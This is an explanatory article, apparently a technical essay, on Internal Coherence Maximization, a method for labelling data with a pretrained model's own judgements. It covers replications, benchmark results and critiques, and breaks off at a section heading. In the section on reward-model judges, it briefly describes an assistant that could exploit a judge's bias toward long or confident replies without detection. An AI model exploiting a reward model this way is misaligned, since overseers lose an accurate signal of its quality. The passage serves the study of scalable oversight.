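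1. Pick a statement, which may or may not already have a label.
2. Give it the label that the model finds more likely, with all the other labelled statements in the prompt.
3. Run ConsistencyFix on any contradictions this creates.
4. Compute Δ, the new score minus the old one.
5. If Δ is above zero, keep the changes. Otherwise keep them with probability exp(Δ / T), and go back to the old labels if they fail the draw.

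Statements that already have a label stay in the pool, so the search can return to early mistakes and correct them. Unlabelled statements that share a rule with a labelled one get extra weight in the draw, for example 100 times the usual. Once "A is better than B" has a label, "B is better than A" is likely to be drawn soon, and the search can then apply the rules to the pair.

The *temperature* T controls how readily the search accepts a loss. At step *n* it is

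T = max(T_min, T₀ / (1 + β × log *n*))

with T₀ = 10, T_min = 0.01 and β = 0.99. That gives 10 at the first step, about 3.0 at step 10, 1.8 at step 100 and 1.28 at step 1,000. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of surviving at the first step, since exp(−2 / 10) = 0.82. At step 1,000 the chance is exp(−2 / 1.28), or about 21%. The logarithm makes the cooling so slow that the minimum of 0.01 never comes into play: T would reach it only at a step number more than 400 digits long.

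The formula also shows why a large α can slow the search down. Every logarithm in P(D) is zero or negative, so a new label's own term can't raise the score, and Δ is positive only if the new example makes the other labels more predictable or removes contradictions. For example, a new label with a probability of 0.9 and no effect on the others lowers the score by 5.3 when α is 50, and has a 1.6% chance of acceptance at step 1,000. When α is 20, it lowers the score by 2.1 and the chance is 19%. Wen and colleagues say that a large α usually gives better labels but can make the algorithm reject too many of them. They chose between 50, 30 and 20 by watching the speed of the search on the training data, without using any golden labels.

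Small increases in the probabilities of the other labels are enough to offset the new label's negative log-probability. If the set already has 200 labeled statements, each existing label needs to become only about 0.05% more probable to offset a new label with probability 0.9. This is easier early on, when the model has seen few examples and each one gives it new information about the task.

Step 4 is slow because the model has to predict every label again each time ICM considers a change. Qiu and colleagues propose a search that takes less computation, called *Gibbs sampling*, for their own coherence objective. Like ICM, it picks one question at a time and answers it again given all the other current answers. But it draws the new answer at random according to the model's probabilities and always keeps it, so it doesn't have to compute a score or test whether to accept the change. A setting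 sharpens the probabilities, as lowering the temperature does in annealing, and they warn that sharpening them too fast can trap the search in a narrow set of answers before it has explored enough. They argue that ICM's objective takes so much computation that it is limited to tasks with a handful of possible answers, such as multiple-choice questions, while their version can also handle free-form text.

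After the search, Wen and colleagues either fine-tuned the pretrained model on the resulting labels or put as many of them as would fit into a prompt. They then tested the model on new questions.

### The version for long inputs

The procedure described so far works only if all the labelled examples fit into one prompt, since the model has to read them together to predict each label. Wen and colleagues could fit about 160 of the short comparisons in the Alpaca dataset. In production data for training an assistant, a single example can take up thousands of *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. At 5,000 tokens each, 160 examples would fill 800,000 tokens. The original search is also hard to speed up with extra computers, because it labels one example at a time and each decision depends on the one before.

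For such data, Wen and colleagues describe a scalable version that conditions on the other labels by fine-tuning the model on them. Done exactly, this would mean training a separate model for every example, on all the labels but that one. They approximate it by leaving out a group of examples at a time:

1. The pretrained model labels the whole dataset without seeing any examples.
2. A simpler repair routine removes the contradictions.
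3. ICM splits the dataset at random into F parts, called *folds*, and keeps statements that constrain one another in the same fold.
4. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on all the other folds, and this copy relabels the fold it has not seen.
5. The repair routine removes contradictions among the new labels.
6. ICM merges the folds, fine-tunes the model on the full set of new labels, and returns to step 3 for the next round.

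With 6,000 examples and 10 folds, each round trains 10 models instead of 6,000, and the folds can run at the same time. (The paper's text gives the number of fine-tuning runs as the dataset size divided by F, but the algorithm as written trains one model per fold.) Each label depends on 5,400 others instead of 5,999, which should make little difference. Related statements stay in the same fold because otherwise a model trained on the label for "A is better than B" could label "B is better than A" by reversing it, without judging the replies.

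A comment under Wen and colleagues' forum post described the underlying idea as a search for the consistent set of labels that does best in *k-fold cross-validation*. In cross-validation, statisticians train a model on most of the data, test it on the part they held back, and repeat with a different part each time. They normally do this to evaluate the model against fixed labels, but ICM evaluates the labels using a model whose abilities are more or less fixed.

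The simpler repair routine looks at each group of statements that constrain one another, finds the label the model is most confident about, and changes the other labels to agree with it. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "True" for "A is better than B" and 0.6 to "True" for the reverse. The routine keeps the first label and changes the second to "False". The original ConsistencyFix would compare the scores of different label combinations, which here would require another round of fine-tuning for each comparison. The shortcut works less well for groups of several maths solutions, since a confident "False" for one answer does not settle which of the others is right. In their experiments, Shrivastava and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the solution the model rated most likely to be true, then marking it and any others with the same answer "True" and the rest "False".

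Two features of the scalable version fit poorly with the reasoning behind the original. First, it starts from the model's unaided answers to the whole dataset, which is one of the starting points from which the one-at-a-time search tended to get stuck. Relabelling every example in each round may reduce this problem, since no early label has to be kept. Second, in step 6 of the pseudo-code, the model fine-tuned on all the labels becomes the starting point for the next round's fold models. From the second round on, each fold model has therefore already trained on earlier labels for the examples it is supposed to label afresh. An implementation could avoid this by starting every fold model from the original pretrained model.

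The scalable version also never calculates U(D). It has no α or temperature, and it keeps every new label that the repairs leave unchanged. Mutual predictability should tend to rise, because a model trained on the other labels gives each new label a high probability, but the procedure doesn't check that it does. This version of ICM resembles the bootstrapping in the 2023 paper, except that the same model is both supervisor and student, and rules of logic correct its labels between rounds.

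Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 6,000 of the nearly 400,000 comparisons in their production dataset and trained a first reward model on them. That model labelled the rest, and they trained the final reward model on those labels.

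## Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM by training a model on the labels its search chose, training the same model on labels from people or from an answer key, and comparing the two on new examples. The accuracies were close on three public benchmarks. On a task that people do badly, ICM did far better than people and about as well as training on the answer key. The results for full-scale assistants are more mixed, and they changed between the paper's first version in June 2025 and its revision in January 2026.

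### Three benchmarks

The benchmark tests used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 models. The 8-billion-parameter model judged maths solutions, and the 70-billion-parameter model did the other two tasks.

The tasks were judging answers to TruthfulQA questions, judging solutions to GSM8K maths problems, and choosing between two replies in Alpaca. Wen's team collected the GSM8K solutions from language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the steps of each one against the worked solution in GSM8K, so the golden labels for this task come partly from a model. Alpaca has no answer key. Each training comparison has one person's label, and the golden label for each test comparison is the majority vote of four people.

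| Task | Training examples | Test examples | Model asked directly | Comparison labels | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 2,560 | 1,000 | 60% | 92.0% (golden) | 90.9% |
| GSM8K-verification | 2,560 | 2,971 | 48% | 78.1% (golden) | 77.0% |
| Alpaca | 2,048 | 933 | 50% | 65.5% (human) | 68.0% |

The direct answers came from the pretrained model with a carefully tuned prompt that Anthropic uses to make pretrained models behave like assistants, but they were little better than guessing. If the score for these answers replaces the weak supervisor's in the PGR formula, ICM closed about 97% of the gap on TruthfulQA and 96% on GSM8K, while CCS closed 9% and 63%. ICM needed a capable model to do this well, and with the 8-billion-parameter model it fell moderately short of golden labels on TruthfulQA.

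ICM beats human labels on Alpaca by 2.5 points, or about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. Accuracy measured on that many examples has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a good part of the lead could come from the choice of test examples. The human baseline is also fairly weak, because each pair was labelled by one person and people often disagree on this task. The result shows that ICM can compete with cheap human labelling, but it is weak evidence of how ICM compares with careful human labelling.

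Wen and colleagues also tried replacing ICM's labels with labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant. These gave 65.2% on Alpaca, about the same as the human labels.

ICM also did much better than Llama's chat model, which Meta had trained on human feedback. In the paper, the researchers interpret this as ICM beating conventional post-training, since developers probably already optimize chat models for such popular benchmarks. But in their blog summary, Wen and colleagues note that, as far as they know, nobody had trained the chat model directly on these tasks. The chat model also answered without seeing any examples, while the ICM model had learned from thousands in exactly the format of the test. The comparison mostly shows that training on a task helps, even when the model produces the training labels itself.

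### Checks for leaked labels and contaminated data

The researchers were "initially very skeptical" of results so close to those from training on real labels, and they looked for a bug that might have exposed the labels. They repeated the experiment several times on different datasets, and they ran ICM on a copy of the data in a new file without labels. One co-author reproduced the findings on the pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku, using separate code.

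These checks make it unlikely that the search read the answers by accident. But they might not catch information that came in through the consistency rules, such as the TruthfulQA grouping that Shrivastava and colleagues described, because a file without labels can still contain the groups.

Memorization is harder to rule out. If the text that Llama learned from included the benchmark questions with their answers, ICM may have brought out remembered answers instead of a skill. Wen and colleagues had no access to Llama's pretraining data, so they argued indirectly:

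- The pretrained models score close to chance when asked directly.
- The true-or-false format differs from the format of the original benchmarks.
- Other researchers found that even training on random rewards raised the benchmark scores of Qwen models, a sign of leaked test data, but did not raise those of Llama models.
- The production data in the assistant experiment was not in the pretraining data of Claude 4 Sonnet.

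The low direct scores are weak evidence against memorization, because a model can fail to show a memorized answer just as it can fail to show a skill. Changing the format does little to rule out memorization either, since a model that remembers the right answer to a maths problem can use it to judge a proposed solution.

Meta did have the pretraining data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a search of it for runs of eight tokens that also appear in the test sets. A test example counted as contaminated if a large enough share of its tokens fell in such runs. By this count, 41% of GSM8K was contaminated, but the models scored almost the same on the whole test set as on the clean part. The difference was 0.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.1 for the 70-billion one. On PiQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the same method found a gain of about 8 points, so it can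 detect an effect. This is fairly good evidence that memorization does not explain the GSM8K result. Meta's table has no entry for TruthfulQA.

Another problem with TruthfulQA is that a model can often pick out the correct answers without seeing the questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length and the number of negative words. It told correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9% of the time, or 62.5% without the count of negative words. They also cite a test in which a small language model reached 83% after fine-tuning on the answers alone. These figures are for a newer version of TruthfulQA with two answers per question, so they don't carry over exactly to the version that ICM labelled.

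This matters for ICM because mutual predictability rewards easy patterns like "answers that deny something are true." A model trained on golden labels can learn the same shortcut, so a near tie between ICM and golden labels on TruthfulQA doesn't show that either score reflects only what the model knows. Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 questions on which their classifier does barely better than chance, and ICM's score on that subset would be more informative. For now, GSM8K is better evidence that ICM can match golden labels.

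### Guessing a blogger's gender

People can give reasonable labels on the three benchmarks, but ICM is meant for tasks where they can't. Testing that requires an unusual task that pretrained models do much better than people but whose correct answers are known. Wen and colleagues chose guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post. They said they wanted to study how much of this ability pretrained models already have, not to make AI better at it.

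The posts come from *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, which contains 681,288 posts by 19,320 people, collected from blogger.com in August 2004. The bloggers stated their own gender, so the golden labels don't depend on anyone's judgement of the writing. Each age group has equal numbers of men and women. In the ICM experiment, the model is given one post by a man and one by a woman and has to pick which is more likely to be the man's. The only consistency rule is the usual one for comparisons.

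For the human baseline, the researchers used Upwork, a freelancing site, to hire five native speakers with long experience of reading and writing. Their labels on 100 test pairs gave the estimate of human accuracy, and their labels on 48 training pairs went into a prompt as examples.

| Labels or judge | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|
| People | 60% |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 77.0% |
| ICM | 79.7% |
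| Golden labels | 80.5% |

Using the human score of 60% as the weak supervisor's score gives a PGR of (79.7 − 60) / (80.5 − 60), or 0.96. With only 100 test pairs, the true human score could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, but ICM would still be well ahead at 70%.

"Superhuman" here means only that the model was about 20 percentage points more accurate than five freelancers at guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a text, which few people ever practise. It probably has this advantage because it has read far more writing by men and women than anyone could. The task involves no long chain of reasoning, and people can easily follow the model's output. A future model that wrote a million lines of code would be superhuman in a different sense, because people would struggle to follow its work.

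Human supervision is also a weak baseline in this test. The freelancers were right on only 53.8% of the training labels, close to chance, so the 48 examples gave the model almost nothing to learn from. The test does show that ICM is not limited by human accuracy when the model already has the skill, which is the main thing the researchers wanted to know.

Two features of the task probably help ICM. First, any pretrained model knows the concept of gender, and the task description names it. When Wen and colleagues instead made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked only which poem was better, ICM did no better than chance. Second, the corpus is free to download, with each blogger's gender in the file name, so some of it may have been in the models' pretraining data. The researchers' arguments about contamination do not specifically address this dataset.

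### From Haiku to Sonnet

The most ambitious experiment was to train a chat assistant without human preference labels. In the June 2025 version, the pretrained Claude 3 Haiku labelled comparisons from the dataset used for the public Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its only instruction was a question asking which response was more helpful, harmless and honest. A reward model trained on these labels then scored the pretrained Claude 3.5 Haiku's responses during reinforcement learning. The control assistant was trained the same way, but with a reward model trained on Anthropic's human labels.

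Wen and colleagues tested the reward models on RewardBench, a public set of paired replies in which one reply is known to be better. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better reply higher. The ICM reward model did better than the human-supervised one. The researchers then compared the finished assistants, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet's production reward model as the judge. The assistant trained with ICM won 60% of the head-to-head comparisons.

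The revision of January 2026 reports a different experiment with a different result.

| | June 2025 version | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Comparisons for the reward model | Nearly 400,000, of which ICM labelled 6,000 directly | 5,000 |
| Judge | Production reward model of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Production reward model of Claude 4 Opus |
| Result against the human-supervised assistant | Won 60% of head-to-head comparisons | Equal on average, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on maths and code |

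In the newer experiment, both assistants trained on 250,000 episodes, each one attempt at a task followed by a score. The judge then scored their replies to the RewardBench prompts. The researchers suspect that ICM lost on maths and code because Anthropic's human labels are better on tasks with clear right answers. They also report that the assistant learned faster from the ICM reward model, about 2.5 times as fast on two sets of chat prompts.

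Many things changed at once, so the difference between the two results has no single obvious cause. The claim about the assistant also became more modest. In 2025 the paper's abstract stated that both the reward model and the assistant "outperform their human-supervised counterparts". By 2026 the paper claimed that the assistant matched its counterpart on average.

The revision also made a smaller correction, to the amount of compute ICM uses. Both versions report the same averages per example for labeling 128 examples: 2.5 on TruthfulQA, 3.9 on GSM8K and 2.0 on Alpaca. The first version gave these as "forward passes", meaning single runs of the model, and the revision gives them as iterations. The revision must be right, because one iteration takes many runs of the model. Each label therefore takes much more compute than the first version suggested.

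### Reward models by size and number of labels

An appendix to the revision gives the best evidence on when human labels are worth having. Wen and colleagues trained reward models from Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet on 512 or 5,000 comparisons, using either ICM's labels or Anthropic's production human labels, and measured their average accuracy on RewardBench.

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
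|---|---|---|
| ICM, 512 comparisons | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| ICM, 5,000 comparisons | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| ICM with 5,000 against 512 human labels | ICM better by 15.2% | ICM better by 6% |
| ICM with 5,000 against 5,000 human labels | ICM slightly better | Human labels better |

ICM improves with a more capable model and with more data. In the comparison with 512 human labels, ICM gets almost ten times as many examples. The researchers justify this by pointing out that unlabelled data is cheap and that some expert labels are too expensive to collect in the thousands, which is a reasonable argument for a task where each label takes a specialist hours.

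When each method used 5,000 comparisons, ICM did slightly better than human labels with Haiku but worse with Sonnet. Much of the difference came from two hard parts of RewardBench, one on chat comparisons and one on maths. Most of the reward models did about as well as guessing on both, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66. The human labels evidently taught it something that ICM could not bring out, or at least made it much easier for the model to use what it knew.

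Moving from Haiku to Sonnet helped ICM, but it helped training on human labels more. This counts against the hope that unsupervised methods will overtake human supervision as models improve, although two models are too few to establish a trend. Shrivastava and colleagues similarly found that increasing the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 improved results from golden labels more than results from unsupervised elicitation.

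Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to beat human supervision once models are broadly superhuman at the tasks in question. Their results don't contradict this, because people can label RewardBench's comparisons well, and ICM should have an advantage only where human labels become unreliable. But the paper's only experiment on such a task is the one on bloggers' gender.

### A reward model as the judge

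The RewardBench accuracies are measured against fixed right answers. The assistant results are less secure because another Anthropic reward model judged which assistant was better, and its preferences could bias the comparison either way. Anthropic probably trained its production reward models partly on human preferences much like those behind the control assistant, which would favour the control and make the 60% win rate more impressive. But the judge is also a Claude model, so it may prefer the same kinds of replies as the Claude model that produced ICM's labels, which would favour the ICM assistant. Without a comparison by people, it's hard to tell which effect is larger.

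Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because the assistant learns whatever raises its score. If Claude reward models share a bias toward confident or long replies, an assistant could exploit that bias without the judge detecting it. Leike had raised the same worry about reward models in general. Faster learning from the ICM reward model could mean that its scores are more consistent or that they are easier to raise.

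The judge in the newer experiment was also a more capable model than the assistants it scored, and nobody will have such a judge for a frontier model. Maths and code partly avoid this problem because a program can check a final answer or run a test regardless of style. Those are the two areas where the assistant trained without human labels scored lower.

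## Whether coherence explains the results

Wen and colleagues credit ICM's results mainly to mutual predictability, the part of its score that measures how well the model can infer each label from all the others, but there are simpler explanations. Pretrained models score near chance on these benchmarks when asked directly, so almost any examples in the prompt might help. Alternatively, the consistency rules might account for most of the improvement.

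### The case for mutual predictability

Wen and colleagues tested whether Llama tolerates wrong labels so well that any set as accurate as ICM's would work. They put sets of randomly perturbed labels, each exactly as accurate as ICM's, into the prompt. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results on new examples. The researchers suspect that this is because ICM's labels are closer to the model's own understanding of a correct answer.

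ICM's mistakes probably fall on examples the model finds hard, so they still fit the pattern in the other labels. Random mistakes also fall on easy examples, and a prompt that marks an obviously wrong sum as correct makes it harder for the model to work out what the labels mean. But any method in which the model produces the labels would have the same advantage, so the test doesn't show that a model needs ICM's particular score to produce good labels.

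The researchers also varied the search's first few labels on TruthfulQA with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as golden ones, with slightly more variation between runs. When every starting label was wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately. Wen and colleagues attribute both results to the search's ability to correct early mistakes.

Removing the consistency rules made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always ended with the same label on every statement. Wen and colleagues conclude that the rules mostly prevent such collapses and often don't raise the best accuracy the method can reach. They call mutual predictability "the most important term", but none of these experiments removed it while keeping the rest of the method.

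### Almost the same scores from simpler methods

Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, supervised a project that did this. He had welcomed ICM in a comment under Wen and colleagues' forum post, but later edited it to say he was "now more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Shrivastava, Roger and colleagues published the results in January 2026. The revised ICM paper, which also lists Roger as an author, came out the same month and still credits mutual predictability.

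The group took ICM apart into pieces that a much cheaper method could copy.

- **Random examples.** The prompt contains a few training examples, half labelled "True" and half "False" at random, followed by the new question. The labels carry no information, but the examples show the model what kind of question it faces and how to answer.
- **Consistency.** The model labels the training data without seeing any examples, and a program then resolves contradictions in favour of the statement the model finds most likely to be true.
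- **Bootstrapping.** The model labels some examples unaided. Eight of these, with their predicted labels, go into the prompt when it labels a fresh batch, and labels from that batch go into a longer prompt for the next. Each prompt has equal numbers of "True" and "False" labels.
- **Confident bootstrapping.** This is the same, except that each round passes on only the 64 most confident "True" labels and the 64 most confident "False" labels out of 512. It copies ICM's supposed habit of settling easy questions first.

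The equal split in bootstrapping keeps the prompt from filling up with a single label, which is part of what the consistency term does in ICM. The split suits these datasets because about half of their statements are true.

Examples with random labels were surprisingly effective. On Alpaca, a single one brought the model within one percentage point of its score with golden examples. Four added about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. Much of the gap between asking the model directly and training it on golden labels therefore comes from the model not understanding the task. On GSM8K, however, the model reached only about 61% with random labels, compared with about 68% with golden labels.

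The best simple method combined bootstrapping with consistency, applying the rules after each round. The table shows how much each method closed the gap between the model asked directly and the model given golden labels. The ranges cover results across datasets.

| Method | Gap closed by examples in the prompt | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

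For the fine-tuning results, the model labelled 512 examples and trained on them, then the updated model labelled the next 512, and so on for three passes through the data. On Alpaca and GSM8K, enforcing consistency alone on the model's unaided answers nearly matched fine-tuning on golden labels. Choosing the most confident labels helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but after more rounds was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping.

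Shrivastava and colleagues note that bootstrapping probably raises mutual predictability even though these methods don't calculate it, because the model chooses each new label based on earlier ones. Their results show that ICM's explicit score and its search add little on these datasets, but don't show whether labels that fit together are better than labels that don't.

They also looked again at the blog-post task, in which the model guesses which of two posts a man wrote. Their model scored about 75% when asked directly, compared with the roughly 65% Wen and colleagues had reported, and about 78% with golden examples. They don't know why their direct score was higher, though the wording of the prompt may account for some of the difference. If 75% is right, the pretrained model beat the human score of 60% by about 15 points without any elicitation, and ICM had only about three points left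 to recover to match golden examples.

### Trouble reproducing ICM

Shrivastava's group ran ICM for comparison, using the code that Wen and colleagues had released. On Alpaca, label accuracy climbed to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached about 65% and drifted down to about 60%. Wen's team confirmed that the settings matched the paper's, and other researchers told Shrivastava's group that they had run into similar problems.

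Stopping the search at 75% would not be a fair fix, because identifying the peak requires golden labels. The group doesn't identify what causes the drop. A labelling scores near 50% when its labels are unrelated to the question, for example when it marks every comparison true, and Wen and colleagues had found that Alpaca is especially prone to this without the consistency rules.

The released prompts also had a small flaw: they ended with a space. Llama's vocabulary usually stores a space together with the word that follows it, so a space on its own is rare in the training data, except before numbers. Given "The capital of France is" with a space after it, the model continued with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space slightly improved the model's direct answers and helped more when the prompt contained random examples. The published scores for both ICM and the direct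 answers it is compared with may therefore be a little too low. The group couldn't get ICM to run reliably, so its comparison uses the published scores, which came from prompts with the extra space.

Another objection is that ICM takes a lot of compute. Because it predicts every existing label again for each new one, doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the work. Labelling 256 examples takes about 33,000 runs (256 × 128), or more if the search needs several tries per label. This took hours with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four Nvidia H200 chips. Bootstrapping with up to 128 examples in the prompt labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes. For this reason, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, used bootstrapping instead of ICM on harder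 datasets.

Other teams have had more success with ICM. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used it with four pretrained models to label 2,024 everyday moral judgements from Norm Bank, a crowdsourced collection. The labels were at least 81% accurate for every model, and fine-tuning on them worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, used ICM to predict the opinions of different groups of people, with α fixed at 50 and the original temperature settings. Each run took four to six hours.

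Mahbub and colleagues ran the search from several random starts and kept the labelling with the highest score. This selection needs no golden labels, but it protects against an unlucky run only if the collapsed labelling scores lower than the good one. Feng is also a co-author of the ICM paper, so of these two successes only the one by Alizadeh and colleagues is fully independent. ICM can evidently work for other researchers, but new users can't yet rely on it.

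### An answer key inside the rules

The TruthfulQA results have a different problem. The consistency rule used there groups each question's answers by their golden labels, although the revised paper still describes the rule as "two different answers cannot both be true".

Six proposed answers to one question can be labelled true or false in 64 ways, but the rule allows only two. Choosing among 64 possibilities takes six bits of information and choosing between two takes one, so the answer key supplies five of the six bits through the grouping.

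The grouping can also help through the mutual predictability term. In Shrivastava and colleagues' example, the four grouped answers each name a different city as the biggest of its kind. At most one can be true, so marking them all true will score poorly on mutual predictability, and the search will tend to mark them all false. The model gets all four labels right this way without needing any information about city sizes.

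Anthropic's announcement said that ICM elicits capabilities "using no external supervision", but this is inaccurate for TruthfulQA, because the grouping comes from people who knew the answers. The grouping is weaker supervision than labels, but it wouldn't be available for questions beyond human ability, which ICM is meant for. The other tasks don't have this problem. A program can extract the final answer from a maths solution, and it can detect that "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A" without knowing which is right. In those cases people supply the rules and the wording of the task, but nothing about individual examples.

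It is unclear how much the leak contributed. Since removing the rules made TruthfulQA results only moderately worse, most of ICM's accuracy there probably doesn't depend on them. Shrivastava's group used the same grouping to keep the comparison fair, so its TruthfulQA results for consistent methods may be inflated too.

### From 2,000 examples to 30,000

GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labelled examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, fine-tuning on golden labels improved by about 10 percentage points. Most of the simple unsupervised methods did not improve, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

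Those collapses happened when the model kept relabelling the data as it trained, so its errors could feed back into its next labels. Generating one fixed set of labels avoided the collapse, but for bootstrapping and random examples with consistency, the larger set gave no improvement over the small one. The group did not test ICM at this size.

Its explanation is that a large fine-tuning run teaches the model something new, beyond eliciting what it already represents. Golden labels can carry information the model lacks, whereas labels the model writes itself can only reflect what it already represents, plus whatever the consistency rules add, so there is little left to gain from them after the first few thousand. Some of the improvement on Alpaca may instead come from averaging out noise in the human preference labels, which a model can do better with more data.

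The finding also affects how to interpret a match with golden labels, because the golden score rises with the number of labels. On GSM8K, with 2,560 training examples, ICM closed about 96% of the gap to the model trained on golden labels. If ten times as much data raised the golden score from 78% to 88% and ICM stayed at 77%, it would close only about 72% of the gap. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of the gap to a model trained on fewer than 3,000 golden labels "is not a very high bar".

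### Coherence as regularization

None of these experiments explains why labels that fit together should also be correct. Qiu and colleagues offer a theory in their 2026 paper on coherence optimization, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They start from the standard machine learning problem of choosing between the many possible sets of answers that agree with the few that someone has checked. *Regularization* adds a penalty for complexity, which in their theory grows with the number of bits needed to describe the whole set of answers.

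Their measure of coherence, the log probability of all the answers together under the model, supplies that number. If *L* is the length in bits (coherence in base 2, with the sign changed) and someone has checked *N* answers chosen at random, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy on all the questions differs from the accuracy on the checked ones by at most

√((2*L* + log₂ *e* + log₂(1/δ)) / 2*N*)

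With 1,000 checked answers and δ = 0.05, the two accuracies differ by at most about 11 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 10 bits to describe, and by at most about 32 points for one that takes 100 bits. A more coherent set of answers is therefore less likely to do well on the checked questions and poorly on the rest.

The description length depends on which model assigns the probabilities. By the main theorem, the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when these probabilities are as close as possible to those of the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is usually the best available approximation of that process, because it has learned from the largest and most representative sample of data.

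The theorem rests on several assumptions, including that the total probability doesn't depend on the order in which the model sees the answers. This is only roughly true of language models, whether the examples are in a prompt or in training data. The theorem covers only very bad luck, meaning a δ so small that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length. It also concerns a lower limit on accuracy, so another form of regularization could still do better in typical cases. The paper acknowledges these limits and adds that its experiments don't compare coherence with other regularizers.

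A more serious gap for ICM is that the guarantee depends on having checked answers. ICM has none, so *N* is zero and the limit is infinite. Qiu and colleagues reply that the model's pretraining data serves as the checked answers, so maximizing coherence alone amounts to fitting that data with a penalty for complexity. This would explain why ICM works, but they offer it as a conjecture with a heuristic argument. They also consider the objection that the search might settle on coherent but false answers, such as a conspiracy theory. They argue that most of these would contradict what the model learned in pretraining, but whether that is enough to single out the right answers remains an open question.

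The theory connects ICM to two other methods, with different degrees of exactness.

- **Debate.** Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and each rewrites its argument in response to the other's. This matches the Gibbs sampling procedure that Qiu and colleagues propose for maximizing coherence, in the special case of two questions, one for each side's argument.
- **Bootstrapping.** Each new answer depends on all the earlier ones, but the model doesn't go back to revise them. This approximates sampling sets of answers in proportion to their probability. The approximation gets worse as the sampling concentrates on the most coherent sets.
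- **ICM.** The difference between mutual predictability and coherence makes ICM a close relative and not an exact case, although the paper's abstract calls all three methods special cases.

The experiments are small, but one is relevant to the replication trouble. Qiu and colleagues ran their sampler for 40 rounds on GSM8K with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 questions at a time. In the best setting, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy usually peaked about halfway through a run, at an average of 45.9%, and then declined. An earlier version of the sampler sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of answers, and the researchers stabilized it by drawing half of the new answers from the original prompt. They suggest stopping when accuracy begins to fall, but detecting the fall again requires golden labels.

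The conjecture also implies that too many unlabelled questions on one narrow subject can overwhelm what the model learned in pretraining. This may partly explain why some of Shrivastava and colleagues' methods collapsed at 30,000 examples, but neither group has tested the connection.

### What is agreed and what is disputed

Wen's group and Shrivastava's group both find that a pretrained model's own labels can do about as well as roughly 2,000 golden labels on these benchmarks, and that comparisons need consistency rules. Both also find that good human labels do better when there are enough of them and the model is strong.

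Part of the disagreement about mutual predictability comes from conflating two claims. The first is that coherent labels are better than incoherent labels of equal accuracy, and the second is that a search needs to maximize coherence directly to find coherent labels.

Mahbub and colleagues provide the best evidence for the first claim. Their model had to predict how people in a given country, or supporters of a US political party, would answer survey questions. They took ICM's labels and shuffled the mistakes at random, which kept accuracy within half a percentage point but made the labels fit together less well. The model scored about 8 points higher with the original labels in its prompt on two sets of survey questions. On one of these sets, it did no better with the shuffled labels than with no examples. The advantage of the original labels was smaller on two other tasks.

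Coherence probably matters more for opinions than for maths, because a group's views on one issue help predict its views on another. Even for opinions, the most coherent labels were not always the most accurate. For Nigeria, where ICM did badly, the researchers fixed four labels to the real survey answers and ran the search again. Accuracy on new questions rose by about 33 points, while the coherence score fell.

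The second claim has much weaker support. Mahbub and colleagues did not compare ICM with bootstrapping. Shrivastava and colleagues did, and bootstrapping, which takes less compute, came close to ICM's published scores or matched them. A commenter who was also replicating ICM reported that consistency seemed "a much larger factor", along with the words that name the task, such as "truthfulness". A fair test would run ICM and consistent bootstrapping on the same data with the corrected prompt, and choose when to stop each without using golden labels. Shrivastava and colleagues could not do this because their ICM runs kept collapsing.

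## When the most salient answer is the wrong one

Without labels, a method can only look for a pattern that the model already picks out easily. A concept's *salience* is how easily the model picks it out, which depends on the model, the examples and the wording of the prompt. The concept developers want may not be the most salient one. Researchers have no direct way to measure salience and usually infer it from the concept a method finds, so saying that a method failed because something else was more salient partly restates the failure.

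Wen and colleagues designed a test, using poems about the sun, that would be impossible without labels, and ICM did no better than guessing on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers filtered them so that only one poem in each pair mentioned the sun. That poem counted as the better one, but the instructions did not mention the sun.

A person with the same instructions would have done no better, so this result is weak evidence against the algorithm. Llama can recognise the word "sun", so mentioning it in the description would probably have solved the problem. The harder case is when the developers name the right concept and the model picks out a different one.

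### Many features pass a consistency test

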